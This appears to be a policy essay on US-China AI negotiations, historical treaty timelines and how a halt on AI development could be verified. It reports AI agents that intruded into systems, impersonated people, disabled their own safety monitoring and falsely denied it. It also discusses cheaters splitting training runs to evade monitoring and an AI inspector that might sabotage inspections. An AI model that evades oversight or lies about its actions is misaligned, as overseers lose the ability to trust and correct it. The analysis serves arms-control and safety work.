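The events of 2026 partly test these ideas, because evidence of danger accumulated quickly while two rival governments were talking to each other. Some of the clearest evidence came from the British AI Security Institute. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended test network. On 1 December the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run. The designers had hardened this network and left no deliberate way in, but the newer model's median cost was only $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access, but the two results were still less than eight months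 apart.

AI agents also did things that nobody had authorised. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June, and that an Anthropic model invented identities and contacted real people to get them to approve malicious code. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and that one of them had then falsely denied it (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation. These cases bear most directly on loss of control, but they did little damage.

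Criminals and hostile states did more. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in attacks since September. In Japan, organisations reported 830 breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, a daily rate about eight times that of the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of these probably involved AI. But the British agency said the attacks were not new in kind and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An official could reasonably respond by ordering better security without restricting AI development.

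### What the governments did

At first, the American and Chinese governments each treated the warnings as a trick by the other. In September ChinaTechNews.com reported that Donald Trump had called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while Chinese leaders and state media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" meant to give America one. China's foreign ministry said that such talk would disrupt global AI governance, and the state-run *Global Times* compared Amodei's proposals to a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). Beijing had some reason for suspicion because Amodei's essay asked for China's cooperation and for continued restrictions on its chips. Even if sincere, warnings from the head of an American company are weak evidence for a Chinese official.

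Chinese officials were also worried. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that policymakers in Beijing had already been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) reported that Chen Yixin, who heads China's main intelligence agency, had warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. That fear could lead to tight controls at home without making China more willing to limit its AI jointly with the United States. But Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up a dialogue because they increasingly need to cooperate.

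Experts expected little from the summit that Trump and Xi Jinping held in Washington in late September. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, saw little hope of a deal. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, thought neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but the leaders could make room for later ones by admitting that AI endangers both countries.

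Trump's public statements were even less encouraging. On 24 September he said that AI would be a big topic at the summit, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Yet American and Chinese officials had just held their first AI dialogue of his presidency, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). (The Biden administration had met with China about AI risk in Geneva in 2024.) The next day the White House announced that the dialogue would continue and that the two countries would set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for the channel in talks with Chinese officials the weekend before.

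Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. The two governments' accounts of the agreement were nearly identical, except that the White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text used "AI" throughout.

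In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, as calling this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Chinese companies are pursuing the kind of progress it describes. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". American companies similarly warn about AI's dangers while pursuing this kind of progress.

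Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump spoke against global regulation, while Xi called for coordination on safety and for AI to stay under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's brief published record of the meeting adds little, and Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) found no written statement of the military understanding from either side.

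### How much was agreed

By early December the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to set up a channel for incidents, and their leaders had apparently reached an oral understanding about military AI. This understanding goes further than the promise Xi and Joe Biden made in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" military operations, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement will work.

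The United States and China had not agreed to slow AI development, limit the training of new models or admit inspectors, so nothing in their agreements would delay training in either country. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that their disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained open.

This record gives Shulman's side some support. About five months passed between Mythos Preview's success in April and the September agreement, which is fast for diplomacy between rivals. Trump went from calling the danger a hoax to talking about joint guardrails in less than ten weeks. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. All this followed incidents that killed nobody, so a much worse one might prompt a much stronger response.

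However, the two governments agreed only to a hotline and a dialogue, which a state that intended to race could accept as easily as one that wanted to stop. The agreement is therefore weak evidence of their intentions. Neither government has said anything to suggest that it puts the risk of rushing near 41%. Some of the new evidence also seems to have strengthened the case for racing. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using.

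The terms of a deal may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of fear. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to secure a mutual deal by threatening to throttle trade. In the stag hunt, suppose that a freeze would leave China with an order worth only 0.4 to it. A joint halt would then be worth 0.36, and China would prefer to rush alone unless it put the risk above 64%. Better terms could lower that threshold considerably, perhaps by more than another year of incidents would raise China's estimate of the risk.

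### How long earlier agreements took

States have sometimes seen a danger and then agreed to limit it. The times in the table start from a moment when the danger became widely visible.

| Visible danger | Agreement | Time until signature | Time until entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic bombing, August 1945 | Partial nuclear test ban, August 1963 | 18 years | 18 years |
| First atomic bombing, August 1945 | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, July 1968 | Almost 23 years | Over 24 years |
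| First large gas attack, April 1915 | Geneva Protocol, June 1925 | 10 years | Almost 13 years |
| First large gas attack, April 1915 | Chemical Weapons Convention, January 1993 | Nearly 78 years | 82 years |
| Report of the ozone hole, May 1985 | Montreal Protocol, September 1987 | 28 months | 3 years and 7 months |

These times depend heavily on where one starts counting. Chemists warned in 1974 that industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, so the Montreal Protocol took 13 years from the first serious warning. The test ban took only nine months if one counts from the Cuban missile crisis instead of Hiroshima. The examples are also famous treaties, and states sometimes give up a technology without one. *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint* finds that states have shown restraint in a surprising variety of cases, including over technologies that many people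 had considered inevitable and strategically valuable. It argues that people probably underestimate how often this happens, because an abandoned technology leaves little to study. This is some reason for optimism about AI, though it does not show that restraint would be easy or wise.

### From the missile crisis to the test ban

The test ban is the most encouraging case for people who expect a late agreement, because it came shortly after a frightening crisis. But the dangers of testing were visible much earlier. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout reached people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing the following month.

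In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests when talks on a ban began. The talks opened ten weeks later, and by early November the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing, without a treaty or inspectors. The halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union announced in August 1961 that it would resume. It carried out dozens of tests within months, including the largest human-made explosion ever.

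Negotiators meanwhile failed to agree on inspections. Instruments abroad could detect explosions in the air fairly reliably but could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted to visit suspicious sites, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying. In August 1962 the United States and Britain tried to avoid the problem by proposing a draft treaty that banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

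Two months later the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both said afterwards that they wanted progress on a test ban. They still spent months on the old dispute over inspections. Khrushchev offered two or three a year, and the Americans would not go below seven. In June 1963 the two countries agreed to set up a hotline, and Kennedy promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days, working largely from the draft he had turned down the year before. The treaty came into force in October.

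The crisis made both leaders more willing to compromise, but they could also draw on five years of negotiation and a usable text. Public fear of fallout helped too, as did both governments' hope of making it harder for new countries to acquire the bomb. This history is consistent with MIRI's view that a tested draft would be valuable when a warning comes. It is also consistent with Shulman's view, because the Soviet Union had refused the same terms before the crisis.

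The treaty also shows that leaders who need a quick deal may leave out the parts that are hard to verify. They dropped a ban on underground tests, which would have required inspections, and the arms race continued. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before. An equivalent deal on AI might ban very large training runs, which satellites and power meters could help to detect, but leave research on better methods unrestricted. Such a deal could be worth having, but it would not prevent superintelligence for long.

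The September channel between Washington and Beijing resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which came less than seven weeks before the test ban. But in 1963 the two governments were already close to agreeing on a treaty, while in 2026 no official draft of an AI treaty exists.

### Why chemical weapons took so long

The danger of poison gas was obvious from 22 April 1915, when German troops released chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. By the end of the First World War, gas had killed about 90,000 people. But the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only its use, so states could still make and store chemical weapons, and many reserved the right to use them in retaliation. The United States signed in 1925 but did not ratify for almost 50 years. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Iraq used it against Iran and its own Kurdish population in the 1980s.

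States kept chemical weapons mainly because they expected their enemies to keep them. The evidence of danger had been overwhelming for decades, but it gave no country a safe way to disarm first. As in a stag hunt, states needed to trust that others would cooperate, and they lacked that trust. The full ban came after the Cold War ended, when the largest owners had less to fear from each other and were willing to accept inspections on their own territory.

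This history offers little support for an early ban either. In 1899, 16 years before the German gas attack at Ypres, several European powers, including Germany, promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. The promise had no means of enforcement, and since the German army used cylinders, its lawyers could claim that the wording did not apply. An early agreement with a narrow definition can fail the first time a state badly wants to break it.

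Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem, because no country expected refrigerants to help it defeat another and few producers stood to lose much. Diplomats had signed a framework treaty in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported the ozone hole, so they already had a forum for negotiating limits. Governments then signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved what caused the hole. The protocol is the best example of states acting before they had full proof, but it is a poor guide to how military rivals behave.

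### Whether there would be enough time

AI is developing much faster than the dangers in these examples did. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) observes that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up. Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about 25 months from now. If governments took as long to agree as they did over the ozone layer, they would sign a treaty in August 2028 counting from the alarm over Mythos Preview in April, or in January 2029, slightly too late, counting from the September summit. A negotiation as slow as those over nuclear or chemical weapons would continue long after 2028.

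Signing a treaty in nine months, as in 1962–63, would be fast enough if the decisive alarm came before 2028. It might be too slow if the alarm came from the automation of AI research itself. If governments then had a year before superintelligence, nine months to sign a treaty plus the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for moving chips into monitored buildings would take about 13 months. Governments would therefore have to halt training while they negotiated.

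The 1958 halt in nuclear testing suggests that states could agree in time. The three governments stopped testing within about ten weeks of Eisenhower's offer, without waiting for a treaty. The halt collapsed after almost three years, which was a serious failure for nuclear diplomacy because the problem lasted for decades. For AI, a halt even half as long might be a great success if it fell within the critical period that Shulman describes. So if both governments would accept a temporary halt with weak enforcement, a late agreement is more promising than the treaty times in the table suggest. But in 1958 each state had reason to think it could survive if another cheated. A government that expected cheating to give its rival a decisive strategic advantage would be much more reluctant to stop on trust.

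### What would settle the question

Further talks would be weak evidence that visible danger brings states to agree, because governments give up almost nothing by holding them. It would be stronger evidence if, within a few months of the next serious incident, a government took a step such as ordering its own companies to stop a training run or inviting foreign inspectors to look at one of its data centres. The idea that danger brings agreement would be hard to defend if an attack killed people and the two governments were still only talking a year later.

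It also matters whether the governments come to agree about the danger itself. American and Chinese testers could run the same experiments on each other's models and publish the results. If both concluded that a model had tried to escape its developer's control, neither government could easily dismiss the finding as foreign propaganda. The incident channel offers a smaller test, because a government that used it to report a failure of its own that the other had not noticed would be making a modest but real sacrifice for safety.

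War games could provide evidence before a crisis does. The AI Futures Project's games would be more informative if serving American and Chinese officials played them, particularly if the organisers varied how early the warning came and whether a draft treaty already existed.

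## Whether a late agreement could still be verified

Suppose an incident in 2028 persuades the United States and China to stop developing advanced AI. Each government must then be able to tell whether the other has stopped. By that time the world will have many more AI chips, and AI may be doing much of the research that the treaty forbids. The suspected cheater would also be a powerful state, able to spend billions of dollars on a secret project.

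### What inspectors would check

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the methods inspectors could use and rates how ready each one is. Verification would begin with each country declaring who owns its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would then visit, count the chips, and leave cameras behind to check that nobody moves them. Future chips could help report their own location. Servers in known places would send a chip a signal and time its reply, which shows roughly how far away it is. A state could fake the reply if it extracted the secret key that identifies the chip, and today's chips probably don't protect their keys well enough.

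Inspectors must also learn what the chips are doing. They can easily confirm that chips are switched off, but governments will want people to keep using existing models, so inspectors need a way to distinguish this use from training. One method is to require slow connections between groups of about 128 chips. A group that size can answer users' questions while sending out little more than text, whereas training requires thousands of chips to constantly exchange large amounts of data. Inspectors could watch the cables with cameras, without seeing any code. This method would hamper models that produce images or video, and it would work less well if developers came to use most of their compute to generate training data, which needs only the slow connections.

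A treaty could also require developers to keep full records of their training runs. Inspectors would rerun short segments in a data centre that both sides trust and check that the results match the records. They would then add up the chips' working hours to see whether enough unexplained time remained for a forbidden run. Interviews with researchers and rewards for informers would help expose anything missing from the records.

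| What inspectors check | Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Register of owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips | Counting chips on site | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips | Chips that report their own location | High | 2–4 years |
| Data centres | Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Data centres | Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves | High | Under 2 years |
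| Training runs | Slow connections between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Training runs | Rerunning parts of declared runs | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Training runs | A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| Training runs | Tamper-proof monitoring devices attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Research staff | Interviews and programmes for informers | High | Under 1 year |
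| Finished models | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Medium | 1–4 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means that the method needs some new technology, which fewer than 200 experts could probably develop in a year. The times cover design and installation, and assume political will like that in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of these ratings.

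Most of the quickest verification methods require a country to let foreigners enter its data centres or question its scientists. Methods that protect secrets better tend to take longer to develop. Governments that signed in an emergency would therefore have to accept intrusive inspections for the first few years, unless engineers had started work on the alternatives well before the crisis.

### Chips that nobody declares

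Cameras and training records only help with chips that inspectors know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that finding hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous training needs less compute. Inspectors can monitor known chips one by one, and new chips come from a few factories, but a hidden cluster gets harder to find as it gets smaller.

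A site with the power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that searched for data centres in satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state hiding its chips could have secret sites with as many as 100,000 of them.

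A state could also divide a training run among many sites, a tactic that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens to splitting bank transfers to stay below the reporting limit. Even if this raised the cost by 30%, a government could afford it. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a state uses 20 sites with 5,000 chips each, and each site draws about as much electricity as 5,500 American homes. They would therefore track chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for suspicious buildings.

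But tracking chips from the factory can't account for those already in circulation. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would trace all but about a million, or 5% of the total. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that growth continued and 5% of capacity remained untraced, the untraced chips would have almost seven times as much computing power in two years.

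### How quickly a violator could catch up

A hidden project would have much less compute than the leading companies had before the treaty, but better methods would gradually make up the difference. If the project has a share *s* of the leaders' compute, and the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of *g* each year, it matches the leaders' pre-treaty performance after 12 × log(1/*s*) / log(*g*) months.

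Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed halves about every 8 months, which makes *g* about 2.8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches about 3.5 by a method that includes post-training, the later stages in which developers refine a model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 for all training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, but describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". The highest estimate, 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. One reader thought that even its lower figures, 16 to 26, overstated the progress in methods.

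| What falls each year | Yearly fall | Violator with 10% of the leaders' compute | Violator with 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (2024 estimate) | 2.8-fold | 27 months | 53 months |
| Training compute, including post-training | 3.5-fold | 22 months | 44 months |
| Training compute, Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months |
| Price of a given test score | 13-fold | 11 months | 22 months |
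| Training compute, MIRI's estimate | 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

The price figure comes from Epoch AI, which reported in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score was falling 13-fold a year. It measures what users pay to run models, so it is only a rough guide to training costs. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, partly because of competition and cheaper hardware. A secret project would not benefit from competition between sellers, and it would benefit from cheaper hardware only if it could still buy chips.

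Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to progress under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency came from using more compute, because some methods help more at larger scales. In one comparison, replacing an older design with the transformer cut the compute needed 6-fold in tiny experiments and 26-fold in experiments 30 times as large. A violator with few chips would gain less from such methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this scale dependence as moderate evidence that limiting research without limiting compute would be ineffective.

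On the other hand, progress has recently accelerated. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) studied the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models, which measures their errors in predicting unseen text after pretraining. This loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute also lowers loss, so this doesn't give a value for *g*, but it suggests that estimates based on older models are too low.

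A violator with a tenth of the leaders' compute would not catch up during a six-month halt, even at the fastest rate in the table, so verifying a short halt at the critical moment looks feasible. A halt of several years would be safe only if the hidden share of compute were very small or the treaty also slowed research.

Matching the frozen frontier would not be a disaster if the frontier were still safe, but the violator could then go beyond it. Progress can be measured by effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. This example assumes that a dangerous system needs ten times the effective compute today's leaders use, and that methods keep improving at the 2024 rate. If states signed now, a violator with 10% of the leaders' compute would need 53 months to build such a system. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so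 if states waited a year, the leaders' effective compute would grow nearly 12-fold with better methods, which is enough for a dangerous system. A violator that hid 10% of the larger total would then need only 25 months from the signing, or 37 months from now. On these assumptions, one year of delay brings the danger forward by 16 months and cuts the treaty's protection by more than half.

### Restrictions on research

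A treaty could gain time by slowing research into better AI methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that countries obey restrictions on such research, but leaves open which research should be restricted.

A late agreement would be hard to verify mainly because AI research often needs little equipment. About half the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing power to develop than eight H100s provide. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of that size unmonitored, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually need many more chips to learn which of its ideas work at scale.

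Scher would rely mainly on informers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could offer similar rewards, with asylum for informers and their families. It could also allow searches at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets its members demand such a search at any site in any member country, although none ever has.

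Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Auditors could work inside them full time, as government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors could also check the code of each large training run for new methods. A secret team could still invent a new method, but inspectors could prevent the team from using it on the largest clusters.

The law itself would deter many researchers and investors. Scher guesses informally that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If methods then improved a tenth as fast as in the 2024 estimate, a violator with 10% of the leaders' compute would need about 22 years to catch up instead of 27 months. Progress would probably fall by less than the amount of work, because a secret state project would recruit the best people it could, but even halving the rate of progress would double the 27 months.

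Scher concedes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, and is unsure how easily countries could verify research restrictions. That depends heavily on timing. While people do most of the research, a secret project needs chips and rare experts, any of whom might inform on it. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips and a copy of a capable model. Inspectors could read everything that AI systems write while doing research, which people would never accept for themselves, but only on chips the inspectors know about. Many of the methods for watching people could also be used for political repression, a danger that Carlsmith stresses.

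### Why approving new models is harder than stopping

An inspector can confirm that chips are off, or that their connections are too slow for training, without learning how a country's AI works. Approving a more capable model requires much more information. The developer would present a safety case, a structured argument that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. According to Scher and Thiergart, the developer might argue that the system is too weak to cause one, that safeguards would contain it, that it will behave well, or that trustworthy AI advisers consider it safe. To judge these arguments, the rival's experts would need to know about the model's design, its training data, the experiments behind the safety case and the safeguards planned for its use.

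The US government would expect Chinese reviewers to pass these secrets to their own government, and Scher and Thiergart think this information might become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. For other inspections that involve reading code, they suggest that inspectors live on site, with little contact with home, until their knowledge is out of date. If AI were advancing quickly, that might take a few months or a couple of years. But reviewers of a safety case would often need to consult colleagues, and isolation would make their judgement less reliable.

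A trusted data centre could examine the model and report only a short answer. That would work for factual questions, such as whether the developer used the training data it declared, but less well for judging whether the whole argument is sound, since experts have no agreed test of that. A developer told only "no" would also not know what to fix.

Verification would have to continue after a model was approved, because a safety case covers only particular uses. Inspectors would have to know about every running copy of the model to be sure that nobody was using it for something else. The most promising approach is to keep the model's weights in a few closely watched data centres, but the security would have to hold even against the country that owned the centres.

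Governments could avoid some of these problems by limiting a simple measure of progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that AI companies use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. Unlike a compute limit, a limit on loss would not become obsolete as methods improved. A company could also report its loss without explaining its methods. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that publishing the figures shows competitors where the company stands, but considers shared standards more urgent.

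Anthropic replied by publishing its own figures. Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that freely available reasoning models still improved at constant pretraining loss, about half as fast as the best of them did overall. If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a cap on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A cap might suit a treaty like Plan A, which aims to slow development, but it would not enforce a halt.

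### How delay could help

Inspectors should have better equipment in a few years. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters or leaves a cluster, even if there is no processor both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could develop a secure device for existing chips in one to two years, then produce and install it in about another year. Manufacturers could also build such devices into new chips. If the world's computing power kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had a device, these chips would provide about 62% of that power after one year and 85% after two. Older chips would still be useful to a cheater, and better methods would make them more useful.

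AI might also become a good inspector. It could review a company's code, watch thousands of hours of security video, and report only suspected violations. The United States and China could even build an AI inspector together and have it test each other's models in a trusted data centre, so that far fewer secrets would leak. Scher and Thiergart estimate that AI systems could do this kind of confidential work after one to four years of development. Both countries would need to know that the inspector was competent, could not be tricked, and would not sabotage the inspections. They could not reasonably assume the last of these, because OpenAI's agents weakened the company's own safety monitoring in 2026.

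The largest data centres are also becoming harder to hide. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. Outsiders would therefore probably notice if a state built a similar site to compete with the leading companies. A careful cheater would use smaller sites and accept slower progress, which would be a serious handicap in a short halt but a much smaller one in a long halt.

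AI progress would help cheaters too. Security planners now define the most dangerous attackers as operations with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart suggest that, with AI as good as human experts, a state might use 100,000 AI systems to defeat the inspections. Inspectors could update their software, but monitoring devices would take years to replace. Scher and Thiergart think trying to design verification methods now that would still work against superintelligence is probably futile. Waiting two or three years could make verification easier if engineers used the time to build the equipment, but waiting until AI had automated its own research would probably make it much harder.

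### Measurements that would settle the question

The most important unknown is how quickly the compute needed for a given performance would fall under a treaty. AI companies could train models with old and new methods on the same data, at several scales, and publish the results. The estimates for scale-dependent methods come from experiments that used at most 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, extrapolated to runs 100,000 times as large. Companies could test much more of that range. They could also measure how fast methods improve when researchers aren't allowed to increase the compute they use, which is closer to what would happen during a halt.

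Governments also need to know how many chips are unaccounted for. The United States and China could each try to register every AI chip on their territory and compare the totals with factory records. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell tenfold a year, a violator with 5% of the leaders' compute would catch up in about 16 months, while one with 0.5% would need about 28 months.

Friendly governments could hide clusters of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 chips and challenge each other's intelligence agencies to find them. Koopmanschap and Barten's detection limit of 10,000 chips rests on one public analysis, and agencies with secret sources may be able to find smaller clusters. Engineers could also try to disguise training as ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart suspect that a state could fool some monitoring methods by training 20% slower, so a method that it could fool only by training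 ten times slower would be a major advance.

Researchers can also measure how much secret information a safety review leaks. American and Chinese experts could review the safety case for an obsolete model, and other specialists could then test how much of its design the reviewers could reconstruct. If the reviewers could reconstruct very little and still agreed on whether the model was safe, a treaty that allowed careful development would be much more practical than it looks today.

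## Whether a share of the benefits can buy restraint

Inspections can show a government that its rival has stopped developing advanced AI, but the rival also needs a reason to stop. Fear of a catastrophe might be enough. But a government that thinks the danger is small, or that expects to win the race, will want something in return, and many supporters of a treaty would offer it a share of AI's benefits.

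### What a leader could offer

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could use AI's benefits as a bargaining tool, sorts the offers into money and other resources, AI itself, national security, and "seats at the table" where governments make decisions about AI. These offers differ in how easily the giver can take them back and how far they spread the danger.

| Benefit | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it spread the danger? |
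|---|---|---|
| Money | It can stop future payments but not recover past ones | Little, though money can buy chips and researchers |
| Use of a model over the internet | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, through misuse and distillation |
| A copy of a model's weights | No | Yes, a great deal if the model is dangerous |
| Computing power in the giver's own data centres | Yes, within minutes | Little, if the giver checks what the recipient runs |
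| Chips shipped abroad | Only if they need regular permission to work | Yes, if they can train new models |
| Promises of military protection | Yes, by failing to act in a crisis | Little |
| A say in decisions | Easily if it is only advice, less so if it is a veto | Little, unless it requires sharing secrets |
| Safety research | No | It usually reduces the danger, though some methods also make AI more capable |

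The giver can make an offer of AI safer by restricting it, but each restriction also makes the offer less valuable. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests sharing models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow models for uses such as healthcare. The giver could also filter a model's answers or limit how many copies run at once.

A giver wants to be able to cut off a recipient that breaks the agreement, but the recipient knows that the giver could also cut it off over a trade dispute. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, warn that some forms of sharing could make countries dependent on a leading AI state, which might then use that dependence to influence them. Foreign users of American AI experienced this on a small scale in 2026, when they briefly faced curbs on access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. According to The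 Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026), the American official Jacob Helberg said the purpose was to keep infrastructure safe, but even a cut-off made for a good reason can harm a hospital that relies on the model.

### How sharing could stop a race

Sharing the benefits makes losing a race less bad and winning it less attractive. In the stag hunt described earlier, winning was worth 1 to a state if nobody died, losing was worth 0.3, and a state had to be about 69% sure that its rival would hold back before it would hold back too. Suppose both states promise that the winner will share, so that winning is worth 0.9 and losing 0.5. If the risks stay the same and both believe the promise, each state needs to be only 48% sure.

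That is a large effect, but it depends on the winner keeping a promise that nobody could enforce. In *The IAEA Solution*, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager look for a bargain that two rivals would keep out of self-interest. In their model, a leading state and a lagging state each repeatedly choose whether to do research, which brings ordinary benefits, sometimes causes accidents that hurt both, and may eventually produce a breakthrough that favours whichever state reaches it first. The leader also chooses how much of its knowledge to share. Under the bargain, the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader keeps sharing other discoveries. If either breaks the deal, the race resumes.

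When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose winning rather than losing is worth 100 to each state. Sharing lowers the leader's payoff by 15, because it is no longer the only one to profit from its discoveries, while accidents from the laggard's research would lower it by 5. Leaving aside its chance of winning, the laggard gains 25 from the deal, because it gets discoveries without paying for the research and suffers fewer accidents.

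| Laggard's chance of winning a race | What a race would cost the leader | What the chance of winning is worth to the laggard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 5 | The leader refuses to share |
| 20% | 25 | 20 | Both accept the deal |
| 40% | 45 | 40 | The laggard prefers to race |

With these numbers, the deal works when the laggard has a 10–25% chance of winning. If the leader lost only 4 by sharing, it would share just to prevent accidents, no matter how far behind the laggard was.

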